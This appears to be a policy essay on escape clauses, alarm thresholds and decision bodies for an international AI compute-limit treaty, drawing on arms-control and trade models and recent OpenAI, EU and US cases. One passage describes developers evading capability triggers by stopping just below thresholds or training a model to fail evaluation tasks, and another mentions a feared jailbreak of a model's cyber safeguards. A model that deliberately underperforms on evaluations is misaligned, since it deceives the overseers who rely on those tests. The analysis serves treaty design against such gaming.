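| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
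| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one author's judgement, made without a scoring method or a second assessor, and some are debatable. For example, Finke rates an absence of AI incidents as highly verifiable, but also notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer was responsible for an incident. "Extraordinary events" rates low on accuracy partly because a supreme-interests clause is designed to let a worried state leave, not to show that AI has become safe. The clause's low rating for verifiability is harder to dispute after the North Korean case.

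Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. On that ranking, an extraordinary-events clause would be a poor way to decide when to loosen the limit for everyone. The paper still recommends such a clause for individual withdrawal. It also recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

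Finke recommends the withdrawal clause mainly on the assumption that a state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. Without such a state, the paper would recommend no withdrawal clause.

### How long notice should be

A notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the departing state to stay or prepare for its absence. It also prevents that state from responding quickly to a real danger.

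| Agreement | Notice | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| New START, the 2010 successor to START | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition treaty | 12 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months, after an initial 3 years | None |
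| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after a minimum term | None |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 12 months | Extraordinary events, but no statement |

(Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty's text requires three.)

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on the time it takes to build a data centre. In the paper's scenario, an outsider that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit before the outsider can catch up. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt was twelve months, but a developer had completed one frontier facility in about four. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile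 of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

The calculation depends on the limit. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A thousand H100 chips at full speed would reach the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. An outsider could put that many chips in an existing building, so members would no longer have the construction period as a warning. At Finke's limit, four months may be shorter than necessary, because the outsider still has to train its model after finishing the building. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. Good monitoring of chip sales would justify a longer period.

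Under *Article XV* of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a departing state must use the twelve months before it leaves to help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterward. The state must hand over its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. If credible evidence later shows that it is trying to develop superintelligence, the remaining members may take protective action against it.

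In 2005, the European Union proposed a milder version of this for the NPT, under which nuclear facilities and materials that a state had acquired for peaceful purposes would stay under inspection after it withdrew. Bunn and Timerbaev report that that year's review conference could not agree on any substantive conclusions, so it did not adopt the proposal.

After Finke's four months, a state is free to compete, whereas the draft's twelve months are for dismantling the means of competing. A state that wanted to leave to catch up with a rival would therefore gain nothing from the draft's procedure, and might break the treaty instead. The procedure would suit a state that objected to inspections or costs but did not want to build superintelligence.

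Drafters could provide both routes. A state that showed credible evidence of an outsider's forbidden training run could leave after four months, or sooner under a low compute limit. A state with any other reason would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its chips. That state would have a strong incentive to claim that an outsider had carried out such a run, so the shorter route should require evidence that the other parties can examine.

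## How sensitive a trigger should be

Requiring a state to provide evidence doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. A stricter standard reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, so drafters have to decide which error would do more harm.

### When an alarm justifies action

Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that a surprise is real. F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM, so the parties should act when:

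p > F / (F + M)

In the earlier example of two states and a cap, a false alarm caused a loss of 6 units and a missed alarm a loss of 2, so suspending the cap required a probability above 75% that the alarm was real. When the surprise was ten times as harmful to A, the loss from a missed alarm rose to 29 units and the required probability fell to 17%.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surprise has a 5% chance of occurring each quarter. An indicator catches 80% of surprises but also fires in 10% of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the parties could expect these results:

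| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No surprise | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so any one alarm has about a 30% chance of being real. Most alarms are false because there are 19 ordinary quarters for every quarter with a surprise.

Whether a 30% probability is enough to act on depends on the response. If missing a surprise is ten times as harmful as holding an unnecessary review, the threshold for a review is 1/11, or about 9%, and one alarm justifies it. If an unnecessary escape is as harmful as a missed surprise, the threshold for escape is 50%, and the parties should keep the limit in force after one alarm. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to about 77% and justify the escape. If the second indicator gave no alarm, the probability would fall to 8.6%, slightly below the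 threshold for a review. A government that dislikes the first result therefore has a good reason to ask for another test.

The parties could also raise the indicator's threshold. Suppose the higher threshold catches only 60% of surprises but gives a false alarm in just 2% of ordinary quarters. The next table gives the total harm from errors over 1,000 quarters, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Trigger | Review (a miss costs 10) | Escape (a miss costs 1) |
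|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 |
| Loose: catches 80%, false 10% | 195 | 105 |
| Strict: catches 60%, false 2% | 219 | 39 |

The loose trigger is best for a review, but for an escape it is worse than no trigger. An agreement can therefore use one indicator with two thresholds, a low one that opens a review and a higher one that permits an escape.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 5% chance of a surprise each quarter. If the chance were 1%, the probability that a surprise had occurred after one alarm from the loose trigger would be only 7.5%, too low for a review. If it were 20%, the probability would be 67%, enough for an escape. Two honest governments with different guesses could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm. They would do better to agree at signing what each combination of alarms permits than to argue about probabilities afterwards.

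### Alarms with a common cause

The 77% figure assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent. Errors in AI indicators rarely are, because two tests can share a faulty harness, two intelligence reports can share a source, and a developer may have tuned its model for both tests.

Suppose the second indicator repeats the first one's result half the time and works independently otherwise. Two alarms then give a probability of 41% instead of 77%, which is below the bar for an escape. If the second indicator always repeats the first, two alarms are no stronger evidence than one. In this example, two alarms do not justify an escape if the second indicator repeats the first more than about 29% of the time.

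Several indicators can also miss the same development for the same reason. If a laboratory keeps its best model away from all testers, adding more tests will not detect it. Parties should therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test, electricity records from a data centre and an incident report from a victim.

The parties won't learn much from experience about how far their indicators overlap. The loose trigger would raise an alarm about once every two years, or only about five times in a ten-year agreement. They would have to estimate the error rates from older models or simulations, as Ho and colleagues did for their warning system, and hope that new models behave similarly.

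### Why an escape should cost something

The error-cost rule adds up the losses to all parties, but a government deciding for itself counts mainly its own. In the two-state example, A gained 2 by suspending the cap in normal times, while B lost 8. A better indicator would not change A's interest in claiming an alarm, but requiring A to give something up when it suspends the cap might.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, analysed such a price for trade agreements. In their model, two identical countries trade one good, period after period. In each period, firms press their government for protection with a strength that nobody could predict, and each government knows only the pressure on itself. It has three choices:

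- keep its trade barriers low;
- use the escape clause, which means raising barriers for one period and paying a penalty, k;
- raise barriers without paying, which ends cooperation permanently.

A government keeps its barriers low if raising them would gain it less than k. If the gain is larger, it pays k to escape, provided that k is no higher than a critical value, K. At K, the government is indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and leaving it for good. If k is too low, governments escape constantly and the agreement achieves little. If k is above K, the first severe shock ends the agreement. Between these extremes, a government in difficulty can pay, return to low barriers in the next period and keep its reputation. An institution only has to confirm the payment, not enforce it, because the other country would stop cooperating if the government didn't pay.

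Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over a deal they expect to last, since they will be bound by its terms for longer. An escape clause makes those terms less final. States also can't tell at signing which of them will need the clause, so they have less reason to fight over it.

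Trade history gives some support to the claim that governments use an escape clause less when they face a penalty for using it. Governments that used GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation, and they invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than two thousand times from 1970 onwards. Some researchers thought firms preferred antidumping complaints because these were more likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape-clause petitions failed more often because governments that granted them had to offer compensation or face retaliation. The usage figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

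An escape clause will do little good if states have an easier way around their obligations. Negotiators accepted this in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, when they removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape and banned one of the popular alternatives to using the clause. In an AI agreement, a state that found the official escape too burdensome might describe a forbidden training run as maintenance of an old model. Closing such loopholes would matter as much as deciding how burdensome the official escape should be.

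A waiting period before a government may use an escape clause again can also give it a reason to save the clause for serious cases. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers this incentive when only the government itself knows how much political pressure it faces.

### Cooperation seen through noise

An alarm may also concern cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose firms have agreed to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price may fall because a firm has cheated or because demand is weak. If the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

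The model rests on four assumptions. The industry is stable over time. Firms can choose only how much to produce, so they cannot punish one member separately. Everything, including the price, is public except each firm's own output. The price is an imperfect sign of what the firms have done.

In equilibrium, no firm cheats, but price wars still occur because demand sometimes falls. With invented figures close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, the trigger fires in 2.5% of normal weeks and competition then lasts ten weeks, which produces about one price war a year.

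The firms even know that weak demand caused the low price. They have to carry out the punishment anyway, because each firm would gain by cheating if low prices went unpunished. This conflicts with the error-cost rule, under which nobody should act when the probability of cheating is zero. That rule suits surprises that the parties can't influence, such as an outsider's discovery. To deter cheating, the parties need a response that they will carry out even when they suspect a false alarm.

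Suppose a state gains 2 from secretly training above the limit, and the earlier indicator is used to detect it. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to 80%, so the penalty has to exceed 2/0.7, or about 2.9, to deter cheating. An honest state would then lose an average of 0.29 per quarter to false alarms. With the strict threshold, cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 2% to 60%. The penalty then has to exceed about 3.4, but an honest state would lose an average of only 0.07 per quarter to false alarms.

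The economist David Pearce argued similarly in 1992 that cartels generally lose efficiency by using a wider trigger with a milder punishment, because a wide trigger is worse at separating good behaviour from bad (quoted by yyasuda, 2010, in *green porter model and aps1986*). Better indicators would help more than either adjustment. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that noisier demand or more members can only weaken the restraint a cartel sustains.

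*Optimal Imperfection* (Downs and Rocke, 1995) applies related ideas to governments. It assumes that governments repeatedly face the same temptation to cheat, respond to violations by suspending cooperation for a limited time, and can't predict what domestic interest groups will demand. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) uses this model to explain why GATT's penalties were so weak. Governments wanted penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations, but low enough that they could break the rules when political pressure became extreme.

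Downs warns that when states are unsure whether a violation occurred, they may retaliate against one that never happened and start a spiral of retaliation. Downs thinks it is better to raise the penalty and require more evidence before imposing it. Politicians may find this hard to defend, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations. They could partly answer that charge by pointing to a published threshold.

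The penalty needed to enforce an agreement also depends on how much the agreement demands. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, work through an example in which both countries would charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

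Some evidence for this comes from outside trade. Downs and two colleagues scored fifty environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between how much an agreement had changed states' behaviour and how strong its enforcement provisions were. They assigned the scores themselves, and Downs admits the scores are crude. If the pattern holds for AI, a strict compute limit would need heavy penalties, which would make false alarms more harmful and good evidence more important.

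### Where the models fail for AI

| Assumption | Where it appears | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The same situation keeps recurring | All three models | Doubtful, if one state could gain a decisive lead |
| Normal conditions return after a deviation | All three models | No, because a trained model remains |
| The parties are identical | Rosendorff and Milner | No, since few states have frontier developers |
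| Others can see the penalty being paid | Rosendorff and Milner | Yes, if the parties choose a suitable penalty |
| Everyone sees the same signal | Green and Porter | Only for shared tests, not for secret intelligence |
| Background conditions are stable | Green and Porter | No, because methods and tests change quickly |
| Parties cannot punish one member alone | Green and Porter | No, since they can deny one state chips |

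The last failure helps an AI agreement, because targeted penalties would spare its innocent members. The first two are much more serious.

Economists usually model trade disputes as a game that repeats forever, as Bown (2002) notes. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government accepts the penalty because of the prospect of future cooperation. Suppose that staying in an AI agreement is worth 4 a year more to a state than an open race. If the state values each year 90% as much as the one before, future cooperation is worth 36, so it would accept a penalty of up to 36 to stay in. That maximum falls to 4 if the rate is 50%, and to about 1.7 if it is 30%.

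The penalty also has to exceed 2, or A would suspend the cap even in normal times. At 30%, no penalty meets both conditions, because any penalty high enough to prevent suspension in normal times would drive A out of the agreement. A government might value the future this little if it saw a 70% chance each year that somebody would win the race and make the agreement irrelevant. An escape clause is therefore least reliable when governments believe somebody will soon win the race, which is also when they are most likely to want one.

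Deviations from a trade agreement are easier to reverse than deviations from an AI agreement. A government can lower a tariff again, although some firms may have closed in the meantime. But if a state trains a powerful model during a mistaken suspension, restoring the limit doesn't remove the model. Suppose the false alarm in the two-state example causes another 30 units of lasting harm, but only if no outsider already has such a model. In that case F rises from 6 to 36, and with M at 29, the threshold for suspension rises from 17% to 55%.

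A missed alarm may also lead to irreversible harm, if an outsider builds a dangerous system while the members wait. When both errors could be disastrous, the formula still applies, but its result depends on a ratio of two harms that nobody can estimate well. The parties should then look for responses they can undo, such as a temporary cut in the compute limit, which sets developers back some months if the alarm was false.

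### Manipulating the indicator

All the error rates so far are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to change them. Once an indicator has legal consequences, developers and governments have a reason to try.

The easiest way to avoid setting off a trigger is to stop just below the threshold. A developer that uses 1% less compute than the limit loses almost nothing in capability. One that knows the cyberattack tasks can stop training when its model completes 49% of them, or train the model to fail a few. Suppose that half of the developers whose models would have set off the loose trigger do this, so that it catches 40% of surprises instead of 80%. The trigger is then less informative either way. The probability of a surprise is 17% after an alarm, instead of 30%, and 3.4% after a quarter without an alarm, instead of 1.2%.

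Parties can also exceed a limit and misreport it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let states convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Downs and colleagues note that two American carriers were closer to 36,000 tons, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. The United States relied on a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs suspects that states often claim a treaty is ambiguous to cover a deliberate violation, so it is worth closing such exceptions before a party tries to use them.

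Gradual consequences give a developer less reason to stop just short of a threshold. If inspections become stricter at 30%, 40% and 50% of the tasks, a developer gains less by stopping at 49% than if nothing happened below 50%. The panel could also keep its tasks secret and choose the testing date at random. The exact threshold could even be drawn by lot after the test, from a published range such as 45% to 55%. Aiming just below the threshold would then be risky, but a government might refuse a serious obligation that depended on a lottery.

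Developers can also avoid a trigger through timing. If a clause requires two alarms in the same calendar quarter, a laboratory with two alarming results can submit one on 30 March and the other on 2 April. Or a developer could finish a model in spring and hold it back until after the summer's review conference. Counting alarms over any 90 consecutive days solves the first problem. To solve the second, the clause should depend on the date training ended, not the release date, and set a short deadline for testing.

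A government that wants to escape, by contrast, benefits from an alarm. It could pay for ten tests and submit only one that gave an alarm. If each test gives a false alarm 10% of the time and the tests are independent, at least one of the ten will give a false alarm 65% of the time. An alarm selected in this way raises the probability of a surprise from 5% to only 7.5%, but a panel that didn't know about the other tests would calculate 30%. Developers can do the reverse by commissioning several tests and publishing only the least alarming result.

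Whoever pays the testers may influence them even without hiding results, because a testing company that depends on one developer has a reason to please it. The parties could instead pay for tests from a common fund and assign testers by lot. They should also require everyone to register a test before running it, and count an unreported result as unfavourable to whoever commissioned the test.

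## Who decides that a trigger has been met

Even when a test is conducted honestly, its result has no legal effect until somebody rules that it meets the trigger. The sample clause at the start leaves this decision to a majority of a technical panel. The parties could instead leave it to the party invoking the clause, all parties jointly, a set number of parties, or a court or arbitrator.

| Decider | What it must be able to see | How fast it can act | How others can capture or block it |
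|---|---|---|---|
| The invoking party | Only its own evidence, including secret intelligence | Hours | Nobody can block it, so it can make a false claim |
| All parties jointly | Evidence that convinces every party | As fast as the most reluctant party | Any party can withhold consent |
| A set number of parties | Evidence that convinces enough of them | Days or weeks | Members vote in blocs or sell their votes |
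| An expert body | The model, its logs and the test settings | Weeks, if it already has access | Governments control its members, budget or access |
| A court or arbitrator | Evidence that both sides can see and answer | Months or years | States refuse its jurisdiction or block appointments |

If the invoking party decides whether a trigger has been met, it can rely on secret intelligence without revealing its sources, but the other parties cannot check its claim. This is tolerable if the claim leads only to a meeting.

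If all parties must agree that a trigger has been met, the laboratory's government in the opening example can block the finding by refusing. The GATT's system for settling trade disputes had this defect. A ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

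Requiring a set number of votes prevents any single member from vetoing a finding, but the right number depends on how many members are partisan. Suppose an agreement has ten members. Three will support an accusation whether or not it is true, four will reject it whether or not it is true, and three will judge it correctly. Any threshold from four to six votes works. With a threshold of three or fewer, the accuser's supporters could pass a false accusation, and with seven or more, the four members who always reject it could block a true one.

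No voting threshold works unless at least one member of the deciding body is impartial. An agreement between two rivals always lacks such a member, and so does the MIRI draft's Executive Council as long as only the United States and China sit on it. Two rivals therefore need an outsider to judge the facts, or they have to accept that each can block the other.

An outside expert body can decide whether a trigger has been met if it has seen the model before the dispute begins. If it has to negotiate access first, the accused government can delay that access for months. Governments can also appoint experts loyal to them or cut the body's budget. Letting one official break a deadlock helps, as WHO's Director-General can with health emergencies.

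Courts hear both sides more thoroughly than other deciders do, but they take the longest. Hungary and Slovakia took their dispute over the Danube dams to the International Court of Justice in 1993 and got a judgment in 1997. States can also disable a court. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a government that lost a case could then appeal to a body unable to hear it. A court might still be useful for deciding afterward whether a party owes compensation for a false claim.

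### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft included a trigger based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Microsoft's licence covered only technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI.

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that the non-profit's board would decide when the company had reached it. Siegler, a technology commentator, adds that the board had to consult Microsoft, but still calls the arrangement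 a huge conflict of interest. By declaring AGI, the board would have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a press report that under a later agreement, made in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Accountants could check such a figure more easily than a standard like "most economically valuable work". But a narrow product could earn that much, and a very capable system could earn nothing if OpenAI did not release it.

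On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel found.

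The panel protected Microsoft against a false claim of AGI, though neither company said who would sit on it. The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. Under the published terms, the procedure began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had reached AGI without saying so. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it, but a government whose laboratory has just made a breakthrough usually has reasons to keep it secret. A treaty should therefore let any party ask the panel whether a trigger has been met, and let the panel take up the question on its own initiative.

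The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement confirming that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms.

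Neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) goes further, saying there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI. That is probably right, but the companies' statements establish only that the payments and the licence for models and products no longer depend on AGI. They don't address Microsoft's rights to research methods, which also depended on the panel in October.

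| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence to new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Payments, exclusivity, research methods |
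| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nobody | Payments and the main licence run to fixed dates |

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the release of GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). If the October terms had still applied, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to take this marketing phrase seriously, even though it was not a contractual declaration. OpenAI could have followed it with a formal declaration, and OpenAI's payments would have ended if the expert panel had verified it.

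Other industries avoid this problem by choosing triggers that are hard to dispute. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites catastrophe bonds that depend on wind speed at a specific place, and drug company mergers in which a payment depends on a regulator approving the drug by a certain date. OpenAI and Microsoft went further and replaced the triggering event with dates and a cap. They could do this because their dispute was about money. A treaty also needs dates, but they aren't enough because a dangerous model may appear between them.

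### Alerts and designation in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets one body issue a warning and another decide how to respond. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

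The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. After an alert, the Commission can also test the model and require access to it, including its source code. With or without an alert, the Commission can designate a model under Article 52 as one with systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. It bases the decision on criteria that include the model's capabilities, training compute and number of users.

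A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed reasons. The developer can also sue in the EU's courts, but the designation and the duties that come with it normally stay in force during the case.

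The alert procedure has applied only since 2 August 2026. No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December, so there is no evidence yet of how the Commission would respond. Article 90 sets no deadline for a response, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. A treaty could require a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days. The Commission also selects the experts. A treaty could instead let several members nominate experts whom a rival could not veto.

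### The American restrictions of 2026

The United States government acted much faster than the EU procedure could, but with less explanation. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block foreign users alone on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

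The order was a confidential letter to one company, and Bloomberg published it four days later. The letter cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that may reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either applies. The rule concerns specific countries, but the letter covered almost all foreigners and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Export law also traditionally controls the transfer of a technology, and a person who sends Fable a question never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

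The capability finding concerned cyberattacks. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, officials worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cyber tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

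Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision in Congress in July. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the same department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

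On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A third ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. S&P Global describes this as a partial reversal, but Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. An Anthropic customer had sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The requirement ended a week later, far sooner than courts normally decide such cases.

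The government treated OpenAI similarly but less forcefully. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in late June after a government request, and Mayer Brown mentions no formal order. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into tiers. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not use the framework.

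The government does not seem to have published a criterion for either decision. When it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, it had not announced any technical parameters that would make a model subject to control, though Mayer Brown suggested that it could still identify and publish them. At the end of July, Nolan still described the government as acting with few rules and little transparency. In effect, officials judged OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, but only they knew exactly what the standard was.

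If a treaty had made the same finding a trigger, other governments could not have repeated the test or predicted which model would be next. They might also have suspected the United States of using safety as an excuse to keep its best models from foreigners. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". Members of both parties in Congress questioned whether the bureau should be writing rules instead of reacting to individual cases.

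Speed still mattered, because a year of rule-making would have been useless if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared. The MIRI draft gives its Director-General a similar emergency power. A treaty could also require the official to publish the finding within days, and have an independent body, instead of the two founders, decide whether the order continues. The first published version could leave out details that would help an attacker.

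### Proposals for an international decider

In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the United Nations General Assembly. They represented the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the signatories want the UN to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

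The power to convene states is modest and probably realistic. A meeting takes away nobody's rights, so governments might let an expert body call one even if they would never let it stop a training run. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. Without access to American and Chinese laboratories, the body would have to rely on public releases to learn that a model had crossed a threshold, perhaps months after its developer knew.

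*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

These institutes already employ people who can test a model, so using them would save the years needed to build a new agency. But they belong to governments, and the American one, CAISI, sits in the department that restricted Anthropic's models. The paper listed institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on that list and would be very unlikely to accept a pause ordered by the group.

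The voting rule would matter as much as the membership. If any single institute could order a pause, one government could stop a foreign competitor. If all had to agree, the developer's own government could protect it. A compromise would be to exclude the institutes of the developer's country and the accuser, and let a majority of the others decide.

The paper also cites the UK institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so an institute might find it easier to justify a pause than to end one. Luca Righetti, whose work the paper discusses, recommends first identifying the evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. He then recommends designing practical tests that come close to that evidence. Such tests would also help an international decider, because governments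 are more likely to obey a ruling that their voters find convincing.

Companies may try to decide among themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. If all the laboratories had to agree that the safeguards were ready, a lagging competitor could hold up the leader. If each laboratory judged its own safeguards, the arrangement would differ little from the companies' present safety frameworks.

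### Easy to review, hard to escape

An agreement can have different deciders for different consequences. It could let one or two members open a review on reasonable suspicion, much as the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert. For an escape, the expert body should have to find that the trigger has been met, and a majority of the members outside the dispute should be able to reject that finding.

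The objection is that frequent reviews would weaken the agreement. Each review takes up officials' time and lets members complain about terms unrelated to the alarm. Developers would find it harder to plan. After several reviews that found nothing, governments might send junior staff to an important one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the opening rule affects this. Suppose an agreement has ten members, and each independently wants a review without good reason in 5% of quarters. Suppose also that a real surprise is so well hidden that only three members have the intelligence services to notice it, and each of the three has a 50% chance of doing so.

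| Who can open a review | Needless reviews | Chance that a hidden surprise leads to a review |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 1.6 a year | 88% |
| Any two members | One every 2.9 years | 50% |
| Any three members | One every 22 years | 13% |
| Any two members, or the expert panel | One every 2.4 years | 80% |

The last row assumes that the panel uses the strict trigger from the previous section, which catches 60% of surprises and gives a false alarm in 2% of ordinary quarters. The two-member rule prevents most needless reviews but misses many hidden surprises. Letting the panel act on its own catches most of those and adds very few reviews. The two-member rule would work less well in practice than in this example, because governments coordinate. Two allies who dislike the agreement could call a review every quarter.

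The agreement could discourage them by requiring little effort at the first stage. A member would state its suspicion in writing, the panel would answer within two weeks, and ministers would meet only if the panel or a majority of members wanted it. A member whose suspicions proved groundless twice in a row could lose its right to call a review for a year. The panel would often be working on the same questions anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites two researchers, Heim and Koessler, who would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

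If the bar for escape is high, a government that believes a rival is months from a decisive lead won't wait long for a panel's finding, and may withdraw or cheat instead. The panel therefore needs a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, and a rule for what happens if it misses it. The panel should be free to treat an accused party's refusal of access as evidence against that party. A party that seeks the escape but withholds its own evidence should remain bound by the limit.

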